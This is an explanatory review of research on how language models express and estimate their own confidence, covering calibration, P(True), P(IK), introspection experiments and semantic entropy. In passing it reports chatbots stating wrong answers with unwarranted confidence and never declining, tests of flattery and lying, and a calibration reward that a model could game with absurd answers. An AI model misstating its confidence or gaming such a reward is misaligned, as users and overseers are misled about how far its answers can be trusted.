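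The simplest prompt asked for the model's best guess and the probability that it was correct, from 0.0 to 1.0. Another asked for two or four guesses with a probability for each, and the guess with the highest probability counted as the answer. Asking for several guesses borrows from the finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they consider alternatives before they answer. Other prompts asked for the probability in a second message, asked for step-by-step reasoning first, or had the model choose a phrase from a list ranging from "Almost certain" to "Almost no chance".

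Tian and colleagues turned the phrases into numbers using a survey of 123 people on social media. They also tried replacing each phrase's survey value with the model's accuracy when it used that phrase. If answers marked "Likely" were right 60% of the time on other questions, "Likely" counted as 60%. Fitting these values requires questions with known answers, as temperature scaling does.

For comparison with confidence stated in words, "Just Ask for Calibration" (2023) estimated the model's probability for an answer by sampling ten answers and counting how many agreed in meaning. It also estimated P(True), the probability the model assigns to an answer being true, by repeatedly asking the model whether the answer was true. The table gives the expected calibration errors for ChatGPT.

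| How the researchers obtained ChatGPT's confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.140 | 0.256 | 0.451 |
| P(True), estimated by sampling | 0.164 | 0.312 | 0.470 |
| One guess with a probability | 0.068 | 0.234 | 0.389 |
| Four guesses, each with a probability | 0.054 | 0.065 | 0.203 |
| Reasoning first, then a probability | 0.110 | 0.323 | 0.419 |
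| Phrase, valued by survey | 0.062 | 0.166 | 0.306 |
| Phrase, valued by the model's accuracy | 0.058 | 0.064 | 0.125 |

Compared with sampling, asking ChatGPT for four guesses reduced its calibration error by more than half on all three datasets. But on SciQ, asking for one guess was hardly better than sampling, so the results depended heavily on the wording of the request. Step-by-step reasoning did not improve calibration.

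On *TruthfulQA*, a model may repeat a popular misconception in every sample, so agreement between samples is a poor guide to whether an answer is correct. Tian and colleagues found that ChatGPT and GPT-4 chose less confident phrases on this dataset than on the other two, so their wording reflected some of the difficulty that sampling missed. The models may only have been responding to the unusual kind of question, since lower confidence across a whole dataset does not require knowing which answers are wrong.

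Tian and colleagues measured discrimination with a version of AUC from research on abstention, which is not the AUROC. The researcher ranks the answers by confidence, calculates the accuracy of the most confident ones at every possible cutoff, and averages the results. A higher value is better, but it also rises when the model simply gets more answers right. On SciQ, the five models compared as follows:

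| Model | Calibration error, sampling | Calibration error, four guesses | AUC, sampling | AUC, four guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.256 | 0.065 | 0.752 | 0.763 |
| GPT-4 | 0.219 | 0.056 | 0.820 | 0.815 |
| Claude 1 | 0.216 | 0.151 | 0.786 | 0.667 |
| Claude 2 | 0.181 | 0.048 | 0.762 | 0.711 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.266 | 0.105 | 0.707 | 0.648 |

Calibration improved for every model, but the AUC fell for all except ChatGPT. Sampling would therefore often have been a better way to choose the least reliable science answers to withhold. On *TruthfulQA*, stated confidence improved the AUC for four of the five models, raising GPT-4's from 0.462 to 0.619. These results support the paper's title for calibration on short factual questions, but much less for discrimination.

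The comparison also does not show that stated confidence beats a chat model's actual token probabilities. Ten samples give only a rough estimate of a probability, but using twenty did not meaningfully improve ChatGPT's calibration, so the small number of samples is probably not the main reason for the gap.

### Why a second test found overconfidence

*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) appeared a month after the paper by Tian and colleagues and reached a more pessimistic conclusion. It tested GPT-3, GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Vicuna 13B, a small open chat model. The tasks included school mathematics, counting objects, working out dates, common-sense questions, professional law and business ethics. When asked how confident they were, the models mostly gave values between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics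 problems, accuracy was much lower than stated confidence at every confidence level.

Xiong and colleagues suggest that the models were copying how people talk about confidence. They tried five kinds of prompt. The first three were a plain request, a request to reason first, and the several-guesses prompt from Tian and colleagues. In the fourth, the model judged a proposed answer in a separate conversation, on the theory that people notice others' mistakes more easily than their own. In the fifth, the model stated its confidence in each step of its reasoning, and the researchers multiplied these figures together. Five steps at 95% each give an overall confidence of 77%.

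They also combined what a model wrote with how often it repeated itself. They sampled several answers by asking the same question again, by rewording it, or by adding a misleading hint such as "I think the answer might be ...", since a model with a firm basis for its answer should be harder to sway. The simplest score was the share of samples that agreed with the chosen answer. A second score weighted each sample by its stated confidence:

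C = (sum of the stated confidences of the samples that agree) / (sum of all the stated confidences)

Suppose two sampled answers are "Paris", with stated confidences of 90% and 80%, and a third is "Lyon", with 70%. Agreement alone gives "Paris" a score of 67%, and weighting by confidence gives it 170/240, or about 71%. If the stated confidences are nearly all the same, as Xiong and colleagues found, weighting changes the score little and most of the information comes from the agreement.

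Better prompts reduced the calibration error considerably, though by less for more capable models. Predicting which answers were wrong remained difficult, and sampling helped with this more than prompting did. No method was consistently best. In one comparison, the text-only approach had an AUROC of 0.522, and the approach using token probabilities had 0.605. Xiong and colleagues call this gap narrow, but an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, so neither approach separated right answers from wrong ones well.

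The results of the two papers are mostly compatible. Tian and colleagues asked whether stated confidence was better calibrated than agreement among the same model's answers, while Xiong and colleagues mainly asked whether it matched the model's accuracy. Stated confidence can be better calibrated than agreement and still match accuracy poorly. For example, when ChatGPT gave one guess on SciQ, its stated confidence had a slightly lower calibration error than agreement among its answers, but the error was still large, at 0.234.

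The tasks also differed. Tian and colleagues tested only factual recall and said it was an open question whether their results would hold for reasoning or arithmetic. A model answering a trivia question may have some indication of whether it has seen the fact often. In a long calculation, one slip can make the answer wrong even if it looks normal. This may be why stated confidence was far too high on the mathematics problems, though neither study tested both kinds of task under the same conditions.

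The two papers seem to disagree most about sampling because they emphasize different measures. Sampling did badly on calibration in Tian's tests and helped with discrimination in Xiong's. The SciQ results above show both effects. Users who need confidence scores that match actual accuracy have some reason to ask for several guesses, while those who need to find likely errors should probably also sample more than once.

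### Whether hedging words match uncertainty

People rarely attach percentages to what they say, and chatbots usually do not unless asked. More often they write "probably" or "it appears", or simply state the answer. This wording can be judged against the accuracy of the model's answers or against the model's own uncertainty. When a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample, stating that answer flatly reflects the model's own uncertainty but misleads the user. A flat statement fails both standards if the model gives five different answers in five attempts, even when the one it states happens to be right.

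Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, reviewed 53 papers on verbalized uncertainty published since 2022. They class a 2024 study by Yona and colleagues as an attempt to have a model describe the distribution of its own answers in words. They also cite it as evidence that models present false information with unwarranted confidence. They criticize most of the field for relying on inadequate prompting methods and using only numbers to express uncertainty.

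Ulmer and colleagues tested five commercial models. The models' expressions of uncertainty depended heavily on the topic and the conversational context, and calibration errors were as high as 44%. For words that strengthen or weaken a claim, the results ranged from perfect use to a negative correlation with correctness, where more confidently worded answers were less likely to be right. They also describe a March 2025 test by the *Columbia Journalism Review*, in which chatbots had to identify news articles from short extracts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, hedged in only 7.5% of its responses and never declined to answer.

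Even a well-chosen hedge can fail if the reader understands it differently. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 language models 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked for the matching number from 0 to 100. They asked each model about each expression ten times and compared the averages with a synthesis of 20 studies of people. The models put the expressions in the same order as people did, and agreed with them almost exactly on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain".

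The biggest difference was for "possible", which the models put at about 51 on average and people at about 37. People were split on this word, with some taking it to mean close to zero and others close to fifty. The models gave most other expressions somewhat higher numbers than people did. This upward shift seemed larger for negative words such as "unlikely", but only by about two points, and Petridis and colleagues consider the difference suggestive rather than established.

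They also gave each model a number, asked for a word that described it, and then, in a separate query, asked what number that word represented. A model that used words consistently should return roughly the original number. Most models did, but a few did no better than chance. A user could therefore read a word from one of these few models in the usual way and still misunderstand what it was meant to convey.

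These experiments test what the words mean, not whether a model uses them at the right time. The meanings may also change in use. Belem and others had found that models gave the same phrase a higher number when it came with a statement they treated as true. Petridis and colleagues, who cite this finding, avoided the effect by presenting the words without a statement.

Despite these difficulties, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (Tao, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) returned to hedging words because token probabilities are often unavailable, repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, and a score from 0 to 100 is an unnatural way to express doubt.

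### Correcting and rewarding stated confidence

Newer models still overstate their confidence on some tasks. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) examines models that label texts for qualities such as politeness, humour and emotion. On one dataset, the expected calibration error of stated confidence was 0.329 for GPT-5-mini and 0.270 for GPT-5-nano, two of OpenAI's smaller models. On another, the errors were 0.624 and 0.446. These labels depend on judgment and are less clear-cut than trivia answers, so the figures may not apply to ordinary factual questions.

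Rescaling the stated confidences removed nearly all of this error. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to examples with known answers, reduced it to 0.031 and 0.008 on the first dataset and to less than 0.01 on the second. But the Brier scores on the first dataset were still about 0.235, close to the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would get. With so little calibration error left, scores that high mean the corrected confidences hardly varied between answers, so they matched the average accuracy but were little help in finding the mistakes.

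Temperature scaling worked much worse, leaving GPT-5-mini with errors of 0.136 and 0.351. When there are only two outcomes, right and wrong, a higher temperature moves a confidence of 90% towards 50% but never below it, so it cannot correct a model that gives 90% confidence on a task where it is right less than half the time. Platt scaling can correct this because it also shifts the whole curve up or down.

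Rescaling happens after the model has answered. Lin and colleagues had suggested reinforcement learning as a more principled way to train the model itself, with a reward based on a proper scoring rule. This is a rule under which the best strategy is to report one's true probability. Suppose that an answer has a probability c of being right, the model states the confidence p, and y is 1 if the answer turns out right and 0 if it does not. If the reward is minus the squared error, its expected value is:

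E[−(p − y)²] = −(p − c)² − c(1 − c)

The second term does not depend on p, so the reward is highest when p equals c. Many reasonable-looking rewards lack this property. With a penalty of |p − y|, a model with a 70% chance of being right would get the highest expected reward by claiming 100%. The squared penalty also needs only a right-or-wrong grade for each answer, rather than labels based on average accuracy over a sub-task.

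Lin and colleagues kept the answers fixed, but reinforcement learning can change them too. If the reward depended only on calibration, the model could earn a perfect score by giving an absurd answer with 0% confidence. Adding a point for a correct answer fixes this. The reward becomes y − (p − y)², where y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and p is the stated confidence. A model that states its true probability of being correct, c, earns c² on average, so more accurate answers earn more. A reward for correctness alone would be the same whether the model stated 51% or 99% confidence.

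Researchers have since pursued similar training. *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) cites *Beyond Binary Rewards*, on training models to reason about their uncertainty; *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, on calibrating the rewards in RLHF; and *ConfTuner*, on training models to state their confidence. Its own method uses the model from before post-training to correct the post-trained model's confidence, without changing any weights. This makes sense, since GPT-4 was well calibrated before post-training. The paper also warns that better calibration may lead people to trust answers that are still wrong.

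A scoring rule makes honest reporting the best strategy only on questions that someone can grade. A model trained this way on arithmetic and trivia may still misjudge itself on medical advice, just as GPT-3's stated numbers lost most of their advantage when the training questions changed. Training a model to say "I don't know" also requires an answer key, and someone must decide how unsure the model has to be before it declines.

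## Anthropic's 2022 tests of whether models can judge their own answers

In July 2022, two months after Lin and colleagues showed that GPT-3 could state its confidence, Kadavath and colleagues began with the probabilities that models assign to answers on ordinary tests. They asked whether models that were well calibrated on those tests would also be well calibrated when judging their own answers. Most of their experiments used four models trained only to predict text, with 800 million, 3 billion, 12 billion and 52 billion parameters.

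### From lettered options to single answers

The multiple-choice questions came from MMLU, TruthfulQA, BIG Bench (a large collection of varied tasks) and two other sets. Each prompt labeled the options with letters, and the model answered with a letter such as "(B)". Each answer was therefore a single token, so its probability could not be split among different wordings. Calibration was worse when the model had to write out the whole option, which is the default format in BIG Bench.

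When answer options were lettered, the largest model's probabilities closely matched its accuracy, even on TruthfulQA. Larger models did not do worse than smaller ones on that test, although they had when Lin and colleagues introduced it. Putting five solved examples in the prompt improved calibration further. Across the BIG Bench tasks, calibration had no noticeable relation to accuracy, so a model could be well calibrated on a task where its accuracy was low.

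A model can answer a multiple-choice question by comparing the options. To choose George Washington over Barack Obama and Michael Jackson as the first US president, it only has to rate Washington the most plausible of the three. To test whether models could judge each option separately, Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above". Accuracy and calibration both became much worse. Even the largest model chose the new option too rarely, and including twenty examples in the prompt did not help.

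This could mean that the models could only rank options, or that they avoided this phrase. A follow-up test suggests that the phrase was a large part of the problem. For each question, the researchers took the right answer and one random wrong answer and asked the model whether each was true. On BIG Bench, the largest model was well calibrated except near 0% and 100%, where it was overconfident. It could therefore judge an answer without seeing the alternatives.

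### Asking a model whether its own answer is true

The same format works for an answer that the model wrote itself. The researchers sampled an answer, inserted it into the prompt below, and used the probability of "(A)" as P(True):

```
Question: [the original question]
Proposed Answer: [an answer sampled from the model]
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

Anthropic's researchers tested whether models could judge their own answers on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA (filling in a missing word in a story), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (writing short Python programs).

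Models were worse at judging their own answers than options written by people, probably because a model tends to write answers that it already rates as plausible. Answers from smaller models were easier to classify as right or wrong, whatever the size of the judge, and larger judges did better whichever model had written the answer. P(True) therefore seems to depend more on the judge's knowledge of the subject than on any special access to its own output. It also misses errors that the model repeats when judging, as when "BMW" received 0.941 on the Volvo question.

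With a fixed, general-purpose prompt, the largest model gave nearly all its arithmetic answers a P(True) above 0.5, although right answers still tended to score higher than wrong ones. Adding twenty solved examples from the same task to the prompt made the probabilities reasonably well calibrated but improved the AUROC less. The researchers took these examples from the test set, so the good calibration results depend on having an answer key for the task.

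P(True) also improved when the model saw more of its own attempts. For each question, the researchers sampled five answers, listed them in the prompt as "brainstormed ideas", and asked about one of them. In one example, the model had to judge whether "James Monroe" was the third US president after seeing the list Monroe, Jefferson, Adams, Jefferson and Washington. The list shows that Jefferson came up twice, and it includes the right name, which the model might recognize.

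This helped on all the short-answer tasks but less on GSM8K and HumanEval. A list of programs is harder to use because two correct programs can look different. In a related experiment, Kadavath and colleagues sampled 200 answers to each question and calculated their entropy, the average of −log P(answer), which is high when the model spreads its probability over many answers. On HumanEval, entropy became a worse guide to correctness as models grew, because larger models wrote a greater variety of correct programs.

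When the prompt included the five samples, answers with a P(True) above 0.5 were right much more often than the model's answers overall. This gap widened with model size, which the researchers took as a sign that models improve faster at checking answers than at producing them. In 2023 and 2024, researchers studying repeated sampling used P(True) mainly as a baseline to outperform.

### Repairing an RLHF model with one temperature

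Kadavath and colleagues also ran a quick experiment on RLHF versions of their models. The models' probabilities looked badly miscalibrated on three tests, but setting the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected them on all three. With two options, this temperature lowers a confidence of 95% to about 76%.

The researchers had expected RLHF to distort the probabilities. The more surprising result is that one temperature worked for all three tests, since the one that Jiang and colleagues had learned on some datasets was too high for others. This would make sense if RLHF sharpens all of a model's probabilities by about the same factor, because a single temperature could then restore the original calibration. Earlier work at Anthropic fits this explanation, since an RLHF model's scores on a gender bias test had resembled those of an ordinary model run at a lower temperature. But the researchers warned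 that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort the probabilities in ways that changing the temperature could not fix.

### Predicting success before answering

P(True) requires an answer to judge, whereas P(IK) uses only the question. One way to get P(IK) was to ask the model, "With what confidence could you answer this question?" and train it to reply with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. Kadavath and colleagues had hoped that a model trained this way would adapt to new kinds of task when the prompt included a few examples. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they chose a value head, a new output that computes a probability from the model's internal state and can give a score at any point in the text. They still thought the verbal version was worth returning to.

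To train the value head, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each question and checked them against the answer key. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with the label "I don't know". For a question with k right answers and a predicted probability p, the total loss is:

L(p) = −k log p − (30 − k) log(1 − p)

The loss is lowest when p = k/30, so the head learns to predict the share of correct answers. This method gives each question its own target, whereas Lin and colleagues gave every question in an arithmetic sub-task the same one. The target can still be misleading. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks at random, it will be right about 75% of the time, so it can have a high P(IK) without knowing what a composite number is.

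P(IK) is an internal signal, but it differs from a probe on a fixed model because training adjusted the whole model along with the new head. Its success shows what a model can learn to predict about its answers, but some of that ability may come from the training rather than from information already in the hidden states.

The researchers trained one version of the 52-billion-parameter model on TriviaQA alone and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python functions collected from GitHub. To calculate the AUROC and Brier score, they counted a question as known if more than half of the model's sampled answers were right.

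| Test questions | AUROC, trained on trivia | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier, trained on trivia | Brier, trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

The trivia-trained model ranked arithmetic questions even better than trivia questions. The arithmetic questions may have been easy to rank, since they ranged from adding single digits to multiplying three-digit numbers, and longer numbers are an obvious sign of difficulty. On LAMBADA, the model gave low probabilities to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%.

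Training on four tasks raised every AUROC and lowered every Brier score, but for arithmetic, LAMBADA and Python the model had now trained on the same kind of question. GSM8K was in neither training set, so its rise in AUROC from 0.624 to 0.752 is the best evidence that varied training helps with unfamiliar questions. The model's calibration on GSM8K was still imperfect, as it went from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

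P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the researchers had trained it only on questions without supporting material. When the model was asked which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) was 18%. Adding a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame raised it to 78%. On GSM8K, longer portions of a correct worked solution generally raised P(IK). Incorrect solutions also raised it, but by less, and hints written for a different problem lowered it.

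### Self-knowledge or question difficulty

The title *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* is fair for familiar kinds of question if "know" means that a score separates right answers from wrong ones. It is less clear that the score contains information about the particular model and not just about how hard the question is in general. The score rose when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer, but this does not settle the matter, because an outside observer would also expect the article to make the question easier.

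Kadavath and colleagues tested the two explanations with 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, that had the same architecture but different training data. One was trained on four passes through a high-quality dataset, and the other on a single pass mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. The researchers trained each model to predict its own success on TriviaQA, then looked at the 650 test questions that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did.

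A's average P(IK) was 0.463 on the questions that only A got right and 0.408 on those that only B got right. B's averages were 0.477 on the questions that only B got right and 0.409 on those that only A got right. Each model was about six percentage points more confident on the questions that only it got right, which difficulty alone would not explain. But A was trained on a record of its own successes. It might have learned from that record that A is weak on sport, for example, and another model could learn the same thing from it.

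A further experiment addressed this by training both models on both records. If a model has information about itself that is missing from the record, it should predict its own success better than the other model does. The AUROCs were as follows:

| Model that learned to predict | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

B predicted itself better than A predicted B, but the two were equally good at predicting A. If B were better at the task in general, it would have an advantage in predicting both models. Averaging each model's lead over the other at predicting itself cancels such an advantage and leaves 0.013, a small effect from one pair of models. The researchers called the results "mixed but encouraging". In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) described them as "mixed but generally positive" and suggested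 more systematic tests on newer models.

### Whether other models can predict success just as well

Later work shows that the text of a question alone can help predict whether a model will answer it correctly. In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a sentence encoder, a small model that turns text into a vector and stores few facts. They trained a classifier on these vectors to predict whether Llama 3 8B would answer a question correctly. The encoder had 22.7 million parameters, less than 1/300 as many as Llama, and the classifier used no information from inside Llama. Its AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on five sets of short factual questions.

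The classifier could use shortcuts. One was the subject of a question, if Llama was better at some subjects than others. Another was its form, since a yes-or-no question can be answered correctly by guessing. On a dataset called ParaRel, the encoder had an AUROC of 0.826, compared with 0.888 for a classifier that used Llama's hidden states. When Seo and colleagues used different subjects for the training and test questions, the figures fell to 0.576 and 0.703. The hidden states added some information, especially on unfamiliar subjects, but shortcuts in the questions accounted for most of the original score.

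Hidden states may represent a problem's difficulty for people more clearly than its difficulty for the model. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) used linear probes on activations from before the model began to answer. The probes' predictions had rank correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty for people, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the model's own success rate. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) found a similar gap, with a correlation of 0.88 for competition problems rated by difficulty for people and 0.58 for school problems rated by language models' performance. The model-based ratings may be noisier, which would lower the correlation even if the hidden states contained the relevant information.

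Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, repeated the comparison between two models on a larger scale. They trained Llama 3 70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B to predict their own and each other's success on MMLU. When the predictor was given the answer, Qwen was better than Llama at judging both models. Qwen was the stronger model on MMLU, so it was more likely to know whether an answer was right.

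Hiding the answer removes this advantage and gives a version of P(IK). Llama then predicted its own success correctly 77.6% of the time, compared with 78.2% for Qwen. These accuracies are a weak test, because Llama answered 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always predicting success would have been about as accurate. But Xiao and colleagues also found no clear advantage for self-prediction in tests without training or with other model families.

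They then trained Qwen3 8B on the combined records of eight models. It predicted whether Google's Gemma 3 27B would answer correctly with an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.707 for P(True). Qwen was trained on thousands of graded answers, while P(True) used none, so the comparison is weak evidence about introspection. It does suggest that when such records are available, an outside model may give better confidence scores than the model that gave the answer.

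Comparisons over a whole test set can hide a small amount of self-knowledge. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) found that pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions. A probe that detects whether one model is right from its hidden states can therefore also predict whether another model is right. On full test sets, probes on a model's own hidden states mostly predicted its success no better than probes on another model's.

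Like Kadavath and colleagues with A and B, Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On three sets of factual questions, Llama, Gemma and Qwen models with 7 to 9 billion parameters all gave better predictions of their own success. The advantage closed only about 5% of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect AUROC. It was absent in the early layers and grew in later ones, which is consistent with a signal that depends on whether the model retrieves a particular fact. The models had no such advantage in mathematics, perhaps because any model can detect a problem's difficulty from its structure.

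Selecting these questions also puts the outside probe at a disadvantage. If it relies on signs that its own model will succeed, those signs mislead it whenever the two models disagree. The measured advantage may therefore be larger than what the model's owner would gain in practice. But this disadvantage exists only if hidden states contain information about one particular model, so the result is still evidence of model-specific knowledge.

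### Predicting behavior other than correctness

Whether an answer is correct depends on facts outside the model, so Binder and colleagues instead asked models about their own outputs, such as the second character of a reply or whether they would favor a short-term option. After training on records of Llama 3.1 70B's behavior, Llama predicted its own behavior on new tasks correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 31.8% of the time. With the roles reversed, GPT-4o predicted itself with 49.4% accuracy and Llama predicted GPT-4o with 36.6%, so greater general ability cannot explain both results.

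Llama may have worked out its likely reply internally and then used that to predict the requested property. This would explain why models failed to predict features of longer outputs, such as the main character of a story. Llama was also no better than GPT-4o at predicting whether Llama would change its answer when a user questioned it. Llama was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o 76.5%.

Even when a model predicts its own behavior better than other models do, the advantage may come from similarity. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the objection that models predict similar models better, and that every model is most similar to itself. To control for this, Song and Mahowald (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, compared models with others that had nearly identical knowledge. They tested 21 open models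 on grammar and word prediction to see whether a model's replies predicted its own probabilities better than a nearly identical model could, and concluded that they did not.

Results from 2026 still conflict. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanations of its own behavior were more useful for predicting that behavior than explanations from other models, even stronger ones. Some of this advantage may come from access to the model's reasoning trace, but the advantage also appeared in Gemma 3 models, which have no reasoning trace. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

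Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, compared models' self-reports with their measured behavior on nine evaluations of ability and of conduct such as bias, flattery and lying. When models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own behavior, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. The correlation with a model's behavior was 0.28 when the same model answered for "capable AI agents in general", and 0.35 when the average of other models' self-reports was used instead.

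On the evaluation of ability, only about 4% of the reliably measurable variation between subjects was specific to a model, so there was little self-knowledge to find. A model's predictions about itself correlated at 0.43 with its accuracy by subject, compared with 0.62 for the average of other models' predictions about themselves. Averaging by subject would also hide differences on individual facts, where Ashuach and colleagues found their small advantage.

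## Semantic entropy and other measures of disagreement among sampled answers

Sampling several answers to a question and comparing them requires no training and no answer key, but someone has to decide when two answers agree. Kadavath and colleagues had calculated entropy by counting every different text as a different answer. By that measure, a model that answers "Paris" half the time and "It's Paris" the other half looks unsure, although only the wording varies.

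In *Semantic Uncertainty*, a conference paper from the University of Oxford, Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023) proposed calculating the entropy over meanings instead, which they called semantic entropy. They wanted a method that would work on an unmodified model without labeled examples. Methods that learned from such examples seemed unreliable on unfamiliar questions. They also took a lot of computing power, and the researchers could not reproduce the training for P(IK) on their own hardware.

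### From wordings to meanings

The method samples several answers to a question, usually ten, and groups them by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each entails the other. To judge this, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa, a much smaller language model trained to label pairs of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. They put the question in front of each answer because "Paris" is not a claim by itself. The algorithm compares each new answer with one member of every existing group and starts a new group if it finds no match.

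It then adds up the probabilities of the answers in each group and calculates the entropy of the totals:

p(c | x) = Σ p(s | x), summed over the answers s in group c

SE(x) = −Σ p(c | x) ln p(c | x), summed over the groups

Here x is the question and SE is the semantic entropy. SE is zero when all the probability is on one meaning and rises as probability spreads over more meanings.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of France and gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over wordings is 0.94. The first two answers mean the same thing, so grouping them gives one meaning a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33. If the second answer were "Rome", no two answers would share a meaning, and the entropy would stay at 0.94.

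Requiring entailment in both directions can separate answers that are compatible. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but the reverse is not true. When Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, some samples gave the full date and others only the year. The method put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation. It can also group together answers that differ. In a blog post about their paper, Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about which organ encephalitis inflames, for which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent.

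Such mistakes were uncommon in the first experiments. Kuhn and colleagues labeled 300 examples from each of two datasets by hand, and DeBERTa's judgments matched their labels on 93% of one set and about 95% of the other. But at a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely words much more common, many answers were nonsense and DeBERTa's accuracy fell to 61%. The best temperature was 0.5, which gave varied answers that still made sense.

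### A small gain on short answers

Kuhn and colleagues tested the method on Meta's publicly released OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters. They used 8,000 questions from TriviaQA and about as many from CoQA, in which the model answers questions about a passage it is given. They measured only discrimination. An entropy of 0.33 is not a probability of being right, so the scores would have to be converted to probabilities before calibration could be checked.

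The AUROCs for the largest model were as follows:

| Score | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Entropy over wordings, adjusted for length | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Number of different meanings in ten answers | 0.79 | 0.66 |

Grouping by meaning improved the AUROC by only 0.01 to 0.03 over the entropy of the wordings. On TriviaQA, counting the different meanings did nearly as well. The model's answers had an average of 3.9 different meanings on questions it got wrong and 1.9 on those it got right. Most of the information therefore came from the variation between answers. Semantic entropy did far better than P(True), but this was a hard test for P(True), because the OPT models were smaller than Anthropic's and the prompt had room for ten solved examples instead of twenty.

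The gain may have been larger than the 2023 results showed. Farquhar and colleagues later reported that bugs in how the code handled tokens had made those results much worse than they should have been.

Every additional token lowers an answer's probability, so long answers can look uncertain just because they are long. The length adjustment in the table corrects for this by averaging the tokens' log-probabilities instead of summing them. It made a large difference on CoQA, where answers vary in length, and none on TriviaQA, where nearly all answers are short. Kuhn and colleagues note that the adjustment has little theoretical justification.

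### Checking text without probabilities

As first published, semantic entropy required token probabilities, which ChatGPT's users did not have, and was designed for answers that make a single claim. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, March 2023) introduced a method that needs only text and works on longer passages. Manakul and colleagues cite the Oxford paper, but they set out to test whether a particular sentence agrees with what the model writes on other attempts, rather than to measure how uncertain the model is about a question.

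The researchers had GPT-3 write biographies of 238 people, and human annotators labeled each of the 1,908 sentences for accuracy. For each biography, the researchers sampled 20 more from the same prompt and compared every original sentence with them in five ways. One measured how similar the sentence was to the closest sentences in the samples. Another measured how common its words were in the samples, and a third checked whether the samples gave the same answers to quiz questions about it. The fourth used an entailment model to estimate how likely each sample was to contradict the sentence. For the fifth, the researchers asked a chat model whether each sample supported the sentence and averaged the replies.

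The main measure was the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the method flags. Random scoring gives an area equal to the overall share of false sentences, which was 73% here, so even weak methods get high values.

| Method | Area under the precision-recall curve |
|---|---|
| Random score | 73.0 |
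| Best score from GPT-3's token probabilities | 87.5 |
| Entailment model | 92.5 |
| Asking a chat model | 93.4 |

The two best versions of *SelfCheckGPT* beat GPT-3's token probabilities, even though they used only text. This does not show that text contains more information than the probabilities in general, because these versions had 20 additional biographies to work with, while the token probabilities came from a single one. Most sentences in the test set were also false, and a more accurate model would leave fewer errors to find.

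The two methods can give different results for the same set of answers. Suppose nine sampled answers are "Paris" and one is "London". Semantic entropy gives the question one score, whichever answer the user sees. A sentence-by-sentence comparison would mark "London" as highly suspicious, since nine samples contradict it, and "Paris" as fairly safe. The comparison is more useful for checking text that already exists, while semantic entropy is better suited to deciding whether to answer a question.

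### A new formula and a version that counts answers

Farquhar and colleagues published a revised version of semantic entropy in *Nature* in June 2024. The main change was to the formula. A handful of samples does not reveal every possible meaning, so the entropy has to be estimated from the groups that appear. The 2023 paper estimated it as:

SE(x) ≈ −(1/|C|) Σ ln p(Cᵢ | x)

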